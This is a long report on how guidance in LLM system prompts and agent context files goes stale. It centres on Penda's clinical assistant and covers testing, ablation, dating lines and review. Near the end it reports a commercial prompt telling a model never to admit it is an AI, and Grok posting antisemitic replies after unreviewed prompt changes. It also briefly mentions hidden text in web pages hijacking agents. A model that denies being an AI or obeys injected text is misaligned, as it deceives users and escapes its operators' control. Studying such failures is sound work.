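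The evidence from Penda suggests that this check is real but unreliable. In an audit of the tool's first version, Korom and colleagues found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct and useful advice. But in a later review, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians had at least partly adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations. To protect patients from mistaken guidance, clinicians have to reject bad advice more often than good advice, and frequent disagreement does not show that they do.

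Penda found in testing that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the tool raises too many. If a mistaken line in the system prompt causes many needless alerts, a clinician may learn to dismiss them quickly, including one that would have prevented an error.

Even experts who review the output carefully can disagree about what is harmful. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version and judged none of the responses unsafe. At the rate Agweyu and colleagues found, a sample of 100 should contain about eight harmful responses. The two groups may have used different standards, and the tool may have changed between the reviews. Penda's team may also have shared some of the assumptions behind the prompts, and so seen no problem with advice that followed from them.

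Clinicians are least likely to notice a mistake that leads to a green check mark, which Penda designed to be unobtrusive. If a clinician prescribes too low a dose and the model has learned from an example to accept it, the check mark only confirms what the clinician already believed. To catch the error, they would have to check the dose independently, which the tool was supposed to do for them. The risk is greatest when the prompt's writers and the clinicians learned the same wrong practice in the same clinics, because the tool would not flag the error and the clinician would not recognise it.

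## How correct guidance goes out of date

Guidance that was right at launch can make answers worse later. Most outdated lines have become false. Others are still true but no longer useful, such as a correction for a weakness the model no longer has.

### Where the change comes from

Changes outside the clinic can also make guidance out of date. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) lists events that can lead NICE, the body that publishes clinical guidelines for England, to revise its advice, including new studies, changes in policy or law, drug safety warnings, and data showing that the disease itself has changed. Any of these could make Penda's rule on urinary infections wrong. Growing resistance to nitrofurantoin would do so gradually, with no single day on which the rule became wrong. A line that recommends the cheaper of two drugs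 could also become wrong if prices change.

The local setting can also change. If Penda opened a clinic near Lake Victoria, where malaria is far more common, and used the same prompts there, the caution about tropical diseases might keep the model from suggesting malaria soon enough. The caution would still be correct for the older clinics, so staff in Nairobi would have no reason to complain.

A third cause is a change in the software around the model. Penda's line about the automatic "Not recorded" entry in the complaint field depends on how the records software works now. If the vendor updates the software so that the field shows what the clinician entered, clinicians may stop repeating the duration in their notes. A patient's complaint field might then read "cough, three weeks", which is a reason to consider a tuberculosis test. A model that still treats the field as unreliable could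 overlook the three weeks and return green without a test. "Not recorded" would also now indicate a real omission.

Nobody at Penda would have changed the prompt, and the vendor's engineers might not know that it depended on the old wording. Penda's prompts already show two versions of this field. The sample records that Korom and colleagues print for the clinical notes stage have severity and duration filled in.

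### Guidance that newer models outgrow

A change of model can make an instruction outdated even if the clinic, the software and the medicine stay the same. Penda's prompt is lenient about missing history because of how GPT-4o behaved in early tests. The prompt still calls this leniency a "Dialed-up threshold", a phrase that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier draft. A newer model that is already more restrained might follow the same instruction and miss important omissions.

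Instructions that correct a model's mistakes tend to accumulate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which developers changed the rules for their coding agents mainly to correct the agents' errors, usually by adding another prohibition. It also cites research that found developers rarely delete old instructions. A context file can therefore become a list of past models' mistakes, with no indication of which ones the current model would still make.

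Khatri's experiment provides indirect evidence that recent models need less of this help. It included four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, where guidance was more likely to make a difference. Codex succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts without the project's context file and 5 of 12 with it. That is too few attempts to show that the file did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit.

The two agents also struggled with different tasks. Of the 15 that both attempted, six were borderline for only one agent. Guidance written to address one model's weak points may therefore not address its replacement's. However, Khatri did not compare an old model with a new one. A direct test would be to run a prompt written for an old model on the new one, removing the corrective lines one at a time.

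### Why a model often cannot notice

Most lines in a prompt are undated. Penda refers the model to guidelines from Kenya's health ministry and the WHO without naming an edition, and its rule on urinary infections doesn't include the year it was last checked.

Suppose Kenya changes its recommendation for urinary infections. A model trained before the change will probably match the old line in Penda's prompt, so the two won't conflict. A model trained afterwards may have learned the new recommendation, but the prompt doesn't show whether Penda wrote the line before or after the change. The model could reasonably treat the operator's text as more recent than its own training. Developers also train models to give that text priority, so the old line may override the newer and better recommendation. Dating the line would help in this case, but not with a change inside the clinic that the model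 can't observe.

Coding agents can open the code that an instruction describes, so they can check whether the instruction is still correct. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested whether agents follow the context file or the code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with Python's basic print command while the code used a logging tool. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. Together, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

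Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, it described the existing modules as deviating from the file. Codex mentioned the conflict only twice. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the information reaches the model. The context file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a web page or file cannot take control of an agent. To test this explanation, the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, so they had already been able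 to work from it but had ranked it below the context file.

That sentence would give the wrong result in other projects. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the developers wanted new code to depart from the old, so following the written rule was correct. The agents in both experiments had much the same evidence, a rule and code that contradicted it. Real projects contain both situations. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that existing code broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Some of these described a change the team was still making. An agent that finds such a conflict cannot tell from the conflict alone whether the rule or the code is out of date.

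Penda's model cannot inspect the clinic the way a coding agent can inspect code, and most patients' records will not contradict outdated guidance in its system prompt.

### The chance that every line is still current

Suppose a prompt contains n statements that could go out of date, and each has the same probability p of doing so in any year. One statement is still current after t years with probability (1 − p)^t. If the statements go out of date independently and nobody edits them, the chance that all of them are current is

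(1 − p)^(nt)

A prompt can be unreliable as a whole even when each statement in it is quite reliable. If a prompt has 40 statements and each independently has a 5% chance of going out of date per year, the chance that all 40 are still current is about 60% after three months, about 13% (0.95⁴⁰) after one year, and below 2% after two years. The expected number of outdated statements is 2 (40 × 0.05) after one year and 3.9 after two.

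The 5% rate is only an illustration. Researchers have measured some rates for clinical guidelines, although their work doesn't concern system prompts. In a sample of 113 recommendations from Spain's national guideline programme, about 78% were still valid after four years, which means roughly 6% went out of date each year.

COVID-19 advice changed much faster. McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 NICE recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. NICE had updated or withdrawn a quarter of them within 332 days and half within 739 days. Half of the drug recommendations had changed within 335 days. These figures overstate how often advice became wrong, because an update could be as small as a corrected link. They also cover an unusually fast-moving disease. Although NICE searched for new evidence every week, it took an average of 29 days to publish a change after the first sign that a recommendation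 needed attention. A clinic that learns of changes from NICE or a similar body will be at least that far behind the evidence.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared the strongest recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines with the next editions of those guidelines. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, about 80% remained unchanged. Recommendations supported by several randomised trials were less likely to be downgraded, reversed or dropped than those based on a single trial or on expert opinion.

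How long guidance lasts may depend more on how quickly its subject changes than on how strong the evidence was at the start. In the NICE figures, recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, while those based on expert consensus lasted 739. Of the 60 quantitative recommendations, 58 concerned treatments, for which new trials kept arriving.

When some statements go out of date faster than others, the overall odds barely change, but the errors are likely to be concentrated in the faster-changing statements. Suppose 30 of the 40 statements go out of date at 1% a year and the other ten, all about drugs, at 17%. The average rate is still 5%, and the chance that everything is current after a year is about 11% instead of 13%. But of the two statements expected to be outdated by then, 1.7 on average are about drugs.

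### How context files age

The comparison is more direct in software projects, because a project's history records every change to its code and its context file. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 statements in context files that named a file or folder and were correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale because the file or folder disappeared. That is about 1% a month, or 11% a year if the rate stayed constant. In projects with both kinds of document, statements in README files, which developers write for people, went stale at almost the same rate.

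Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61% of the stale statements, usually in the same set of changes that moved the code. Statements that weren't fixed then tended to stay. The other 39% were still there when the study ended, a median of 59 days after they had become wrong.

Half of the statements that went stale did so within about 20 days of being written. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams are often still reorganising the code when they write the file. But Ghimire and Damian followed most statements for less than two months, so they could not have seen many that lasted a year and then went stale.

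Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an existing documentation checker to look for references to functions, files and other items that no longer existed in the code. The tool flagged at least one stale reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories, although it flagged only 1.27% of all references. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were actually stale. The tool also missed references that developers added to a file after its first version, so the true share of repositories with stale references could be higher or lower.

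Estimates of how often people update these files vary widely. Ghimire and Damian found that 38% had never been edited, over about two months for the typical file. Xu and Wu cite a figure of 73.8% for AI configuration files in 441 company repositories. By contrast, in a census of popular projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers had edited about four in five sets of instructions. An unedited file may still be correct, but there is no edit to suggest that anyone has checked it.

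The table applies the measured rates to a prompt with 40 statements, assuming that nobody corrects the statements and that they go out of date independently.

| Kind of statement | Approximate yearly rate | Expected to be outdated after one year | Chance that all 40 are current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 2 | 13% |
| Recommendations in Spanish national guidelines | 6% | 2.4 | 8% |
| Files and folders named in context files (Ghimire and Damian) | 11% | 4.5 | Under 1% |
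| NICE advice on COVID-19 (McFarlane and colleagues) | 27% | 11 | Close to zero |
| NICE advice on COVID-19 drugs (McFarlane and colleagues) | 53% | 21 | Close to zero |

A rate near the top of the table seems more plausible for a clinic's prompt than one near the bottom, because COVID-19 advice was exceptional. But the guideline figures cover only changes in medical evidence, and new equipment, software updates and changes of model would all add to the rate.

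### Whether statements go out of date independently

The last column of the table assumes that statements go out of date independently. This is doubtful, because one event can make several statements outdated at once. For instance, a new Kenyan recommendation on urinary infections could make all three of Penda's mentions of nitrofurantoin outdated.

The NICE data show a similar pattern. Half of the recommendations had ended by day 739, and half of the rest ended in the next six weeks. At a steady rate, that second drop would have taken another two years. The most likely explanation is that NICE withdrew many recommendations in batches.

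Stale references in code also seem to cluster. The repositories that Treude and Baltes studied contained an average of 51 verified references. If each reference had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, about 48% of repositories of that size would have at least one, roughly twice the 23.0% they found. If statements in context files also went stale independently, a file with nine statements, the median in Ghimire and Damian's sample, would have a 21% chance of at least one going stale, but this happened in only 12% of projects. Both comparisons are inexact because projects differ in how many references they contain and how quickly their code changes, which could account for part of the gap.

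The formula underestimates the chance that every statement is current if statements expire in clusters. Suppose the 40 statements form ten groups of four, and the statements in each group always expire together. At 5% a year, the chance that all are current after one year is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, instead of 13%. The expected number of outdated statements is still two, but if any are outdated, at least four are. They may also support each other, as an outdated rule and an outdated example would, which leaves the model with even less evidence that either is outdated.

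### Few recorded failures

Few published cases show a stale instruction causing a wrong answer in real use. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes guiding coding agents with written specifications on a complex project, reports at least two. In one, a specification for the combat system still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced. The agent connected the damage calculations to the old fields, and the code looked correct. The developers found both errors during the same session, but only through testing, and had to work out the cause themselves.

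Other records show that guidance was outdated but not what effect it had. Xu and Wu report that Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a tool for building web pages. For the next 13 days, a file for agents still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. In the repository for Codex itself, a context file contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. Maintainers later corrected both files.

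No comparable case has emerged from Penda's studies. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the studies were short and took place too soon after the tool was introduced for many lines of its prompt to have gone out of date.

Outdated instructions are also harder to identify in a clinic than in a software project. Codex's maintainers can look up the day a file disappeared and the day somebody corrected the instruction. A clinic may have no record of when a test became available or when clinicians changed how they used a field. If a clinician reports a strange alert, the staff may reasonably blame the model, which also makes mistakes when its instructions are current. To trace the alert to an outdated line, they would need the version of the prompt the model received that day.

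## Ways to test, date and correct the guidance

If a clinic saves a dated copy of its prompt at every edit, staff can look up what the model received on the day of a strange alert. Saving copies takes almost no effort, but it does not show which line caused the alert or whether a new wording would be better. To find that out, the clinic needs cases with known answers and feedback from the people who use the tool.

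### A test set that practitioners write

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Practitioners write cases and the answers they would accept, and the team reruns every case whenever it edits the prompt or changes the model. One case for Penda might be an adult with a cold whose clinician prescribed Zefcolin. The model would pass if it treated the drug as a cough syrup.

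*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen test set that covers core tasks and failures the team has already seen. The tests run automatically after a new model version, a prompt edit or a major update to the document store.

A new model can fail some of these cases even if it is better on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied answers that an older model got right and its successor got wrong. For instance, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the older version had got right. These were small models, and a clinic using a larger one might lose fewer answers. But no single signal, such as the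 model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would change, so a team cannot safely rerun only the cases that look risky.

The loss also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. With a second prompt, losses were much higher in nearly all the model families tested. A clinic therefore can't rely on another organisation's report that an upgrade went smoothly.

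An LLM may answer the same case differently on two runs, so a single failure proves little. An overall average can also hide a serious problem if gains elsewhere offset it. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to track groups of related cases instead. Penda could group the cases in which the clinician omitted a test that the clinic cannot do, and investigate when several start to fail together.

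Writing the cases takes practitioners' time, but some can come from daily use. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) describes how this works at Anterior, whose AI reviews treatment requests for health insurers. Clinicians mark an output as right or wrong and label the type of error while they have the patient's record open. An engineer can then work on, say, 100 recent cases with the same type of error. Lovejoy reports that the F1 score, a combined measure of wrong and missed approvals, rose from 95.7% to 99.2% in eight weeks with one customer, but gives no sample size.

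A test set cannot catch an error that nobody thought to test for. A wrong line in the prompt will also pass if the people who wrote the test cases share the prompt writer's mistake.

### Removing one line at a time

Regression tests show whether the whole prompt still works, while ablation can show whether a particular line helps. In April 2026, after several weeks of tests had found no harm, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting most of the coding agent's final replies to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers investigating users' complaints then removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of each one. One test showed that the new line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

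The line was about length, but it harmed the quality of the code. A clinic that tests a line by removing it should therefore run a broader sample of cases as well as those the line is meant to affect.

Suppose Penda wants to know whether its rule on urinary infections helps. It runs 300 records of patients with such infections through the model twice, once with the full prompt and once without the rule. The model gets 270 right with the rule (90%) and 255 without it (85%). Removing the rule makes 21 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. The other 273 cases have the same result both times, so they give no reason to prefer either version.

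If the rule made no difference, each of the 27 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 6 would then occur about 0.6% of the time, so Penda has good reason to keep the rule. With only 100 cases, the same five-point drop might come from 7 losses and 2 gains. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, which is too often to tell whether the rule made a difference.

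The number of cases needed depends on how many answers change. Let d be the share of cases that change between right and wrong, and let δ be the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The table applies this to a five-point drop (δ = 0.05).

| Right answers lost without the line | Right answers gained without the line | Cases needed |
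|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7% | 2% | 280 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |

Penda can compare the two versions with far fewer patients by running both on the same records. Testing them on different patients would take nearly 700 per version to detect a drop from 90% to 85%. Using the same records also saves clinicians' time, because they only have to judge the cases in which the colour or the recommended action changed.

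Some changes in a model's answers are random, so it helps to run each case several times. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removed each of three parts of a prompt in turn and sampled five answers each time. In one arithmetic puzzle, removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none of the answers. But with a different part removed, one of the five answers followed that instruction. A line that seems to have no effect may therefore start to have one after another edit.

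Repetition can also hide a line's effect. *Beyond Recall* (2026) found no clear effect from removing single sentences from descriptions of how a person behaves, possibly because other sentences conveyed the same information. Penda's treatment prompt mentions nitrofurantoin in both a rule and an example, so a tester who removes only the rule might wrongly conclude that the model needs neither.

Some lines are worth keeping even if a test shows no benefit from them. A warning that prevents one dangerous dose in 1,000 visits will probably make no difference in a test with 300 records, but a clinic may still want to keep it. Other lines are needed for the tool to work properly. *Imperative Interference* (2026) divides an earlier Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks, only 22 of which could be removed without breaking tools or security rules.

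Testing 40 lines on 280 cases each, with and without the line, would take 22,400 model calls. Penda's tool already makes more than 8,000 a day, so the computing cost is modest, but the cases would be expensive. If each line needed its own set, Penda would need 11,200 cases, more than the 7,606 scenarios that 145 Kenyan nurses wrote for PATH. Penda would have to choose which lines to test, perhaps starting with those that clinicians complain about.

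An easier check needs no cases. *Arbiter* (2026) describes a program that compares blocks of a prompt and looks for contradictions, duplicates and unclear priorities. The program found 21 such patterns in Claude Code's prompt. A check like this could find the two lines in Penda's prompt that give different colours for a missing respiratory rate, but a clinician would still have to decide which colour is right.

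### A source, an owner, a scope and a review date

Ablation shows whether the expected answers depend on a line of guidance, but if those answers are out of date, it will favour keeping an outdated line. A separate record for each line makes that line easier to check against current facts. The entries below are illustrations, not Penda's records.

| Line in the prompt | Source | Owner | Scope | Next review |
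|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zefcolin is a cough syrup for adults and children over two | Product label | Pharmacist | All clinics | In a year, or when the label changes |
| Cotrimoxazole is not a first choice for urinary infections | National guideline, with edition and page | Clinical quality lead | Adults and pregnant women | In six months, or when a new edition appears |
| Do not over-index on tropical diseases | Early tests with GPT-4o | An engineer and a clinician | Nairobi clinics, this model only | At any change of model, or when a clinic opens elsewhere |

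Filling in the scope can expose a problem before any testing. Someone completing the second row would have to decide whether the rule covers kidney infections as well as bladder infections. The scope can also specify which model the guidance applies to. After the problem with Claude Code, Anthropic told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the model they were written for.

The review date limits how long an error can last. If a line is equally likely to go out of date at any time, an outdated line will stay in the prompt for half the review interval on average. That is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Reviewing 40 lines twice a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 13 hours a year. It makes sense to spend more of that time on drug recommendations than on lines that rarely change.

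Most of this record can stay outside the prompt to save tokens, but the date of a medical recommendation may be worth including. None of this helps if the owner confirms a line from memory instead of checking the source, or leaves the clinic and nobody takes over.

### Moving fast-changing facts to retrieval

Facts that change often may be easier to maintain in a document store than in a prompt. Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*, built such a store from European heart guidelines. For each question, their system searched by meaning and by keywords, such as drug names, and gave the model the ten most useful entries. In the prompt, they instructed the model to answer only from these entries, cite the source and prefer newer guidelines.

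The system answered 73.5% of 306 exam questions correctly, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 alone and 44.0% for GPT-3.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the system also had a more detailed prompt with a step-by-step method for answering. The models are several generations old, and current ones would probably get more of the questions right without help.

Retrieval suits some of a clinic's facts better than others. A keyword search could find a note on Zefcolin, because the drug's name appears in the record whenever somebody prescribes it. Retrieval suits the pharmacy's stock even better, because the software could read the stock records directly and nobody would have to write a note. But the line about the missing scanner should stay in the prompt, because a search might not find it when it's needed.

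A document store also goes out of date. Radke and colleagues used guidelines available as of 2024, and the European Society of Cardiology may publish four or five at each annual congress. The researchers report that the store can be updated within minutes, but converting the files introduced errors that people had to correct by hand. Every document therefore needs an owner and a review date, like each line in the prompt.

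Some of the exam's official answers were also based on outdated guidelines, particularly on infections of the heart's lining, so the system was marked wrong for answers that matched the latest ones. A clinic that tested its assistant on such questions might undo a correct update because it lowered the score.

Retrieval also takes time. Penda's tool answered in under three seconds on average after engineers sped it up, and a slow search could again make advice arrive too late.

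### Asking the model to report conflicts

When a line in the system prompt seems suspicious, the model can report the problem whether it obeys the line or overrides it. Reporting it gives the operator a chance to correct the line.

Xu and Wu added a sentence to users' instruction files to make coding agents follow existing code. It also asked the agents to list every inconsistency between the code and the documentation. With this sentence, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Codex had rarely reported them without it, so its failure to report them was not due to an inability to notice them.

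The sentence combined two instructions, so the experiment does not show the effect of asking for reports alone. Claude Code had usually reported the conflict without being asked but still followed the outdated file, which suggests that reporting alone may not change what a model does. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every project contained a conflict.

False alarms matter more in a clinic, where the model cannot open a file to check. Suppose 2 of a prompt's 40 lines are wrong, and the model flags 80% of wrong lines and 5% of correct ones. On average it would flag 1.6 wrong lines and 1.9 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. Checking three or four lines is still much less work than checking 40.

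Penda could add a field to the model's reply for such conflicts and send the entries to the clinical quality team, so that clinicians would not get more pop-ups. But the clinician would need an immediate warning about a potentially dangerous dose. The method would miss errors about facts not covered by the model's training, such as what equipment a clinic has.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

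Once a tool is in use, clinicians' responses to it provide further evidence. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response for at least one stage was red. The colour usually changes if the clinician fixes the problem, and stays red if they change nothing.

The rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Korom and colleagues could compare the two groups because the software ran in shadow mode for clinicians without AI Consult, logging alerts without showing them. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the tool, so Penda knew the alerts were having little effect.

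A high rate of alerts left red may mean that clinicians do not see the alerts, do not read them, or read them and decide not to act. Not acting can be the right decision if the guidance is wrong. For example, if a prompt required a test that no clinic could do, even the most careful clinician would leave the alert red. Penda reviewed its red alerts before coaching anyone and found that they were generally of high quality.

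When most clinicians leave the same kind of alert unresolved, the line of guidance behind it is worth checking. A single clinician who leaves many kinds unresolved may instead need help with the tool. Toward the end of Penda's study, the share of visits left in red rose again among the clinicians who left the most, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Penda also compared the final colour with independent physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error.

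| Type of error | Final response red | Final response yellow | Final response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours matched the physicians' judgement fairly well except for investigations, where errors were about equally common under all three colours. The estimate for red is imprecise, but Penda might still look first for faulty guidance on investigations, because that is the stage where good advice depends most on what a clinic can do. The "left in red" rate misses the treatment errors that physicians found in a third of the visits that ended in green (last row).

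The rate can also fall without any improvement in care, because a clinician may be able to clear an alert by rewording the notes. Penda showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which encouraged them to act on good alerts but also gave them a reason to reword notes.

Shadow mode could also test a new prompt. The software would run the old and new prompts on the same visits, show only the old one's alerts, and log the differences for physicians to review. This would roughly double the model's cost, which was $0.04 per patient in the randomised trial. The test would not show how clinicians respond to the new alerts. The software may also log an urgent warning that nobody sees, as happened with the young adult with chest pain who later died. A clinic that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand which hidden alerts somebody must read immediately.

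### Reviewing edits before release

An untested edit can cause harm within hours. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok gave unprompted replies about race relations in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised further checks and began publishing its prompts.

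Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced them to a software update that had added old instructions to the prompt and was live for 16 hours. xAI used ablations to identify three lines as the cause, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

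xAI's full statement, reposted on the web page *groks instructies*, explains that the company normally tests Grok's system prompt before release. But the old instructions came from a change elsewhere in the software, so those tests may never have covered the text the model received. This is xAI's own account, and Willison (2026) quotes a developer who doubts that a prompt change alone could explain such extreme behaviour. Even so, it is a good reason to test the final assembled prompt after any software change. At Penda, that would include changes by the records software vendor.

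Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release. A clinic could similarly try an edit at one site first. This would delay useful corrections, so the clinic would also need a faster way to remove a dangerous line.

### Who should be able to read and challenge the prompt

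Reviewers inside an organisation may share its blind spots, which is one argument for letting outsiders read the prompt. Penda published its prompts, so any pharmacist or researcher can look for contradictions in them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts.

Keeping prompts secret can also hide instructions that work against users. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed prompts from 88 commercial products and found at least one such instruction in about 40% of them. One prompt told the model never to admit that it was an AI.

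Publishing a prompt can help attackers find weaknesses, users get around safety rules and competitors copy the work. It could also show pupils their homework solutions, which a tutor's prompt may contain. These reasons for confidentiality are weaker for most of a clinic's guidance, since a clinic gains little by hiding which drug it prescribes first. Few-shot examples need more care, because a sample record based on a real patient could reveal private information.

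Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which independent auditors review confidential prompts before release and publish whether each one meets a common standard. The proposed criteria include privacy, honesty and manipulation. An auditor applying them could approve a prompt with the wrong dose of amoxicillin, so a clinic would also need clinicians to review its prompts.

Publishing a prompt is useful only if the published text matches the text in use. The lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 were missing from the prompts it had published. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

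Clinicians who use a tool every day should be able to read its prompt, even if the public cannot, and they need a way to challenge it. Anterior's clinicians can propose a missing fact on the screen where they mark an answer wrong, and the team tests the proposal before releasing it. A clinic could add a similar option to each alert and send the challenge to the owner of the relevant prompt line, with a deadline for a reply. If the challenge concerned a possible danger to patients, the clinic could suspend the line until the owner had checked it.
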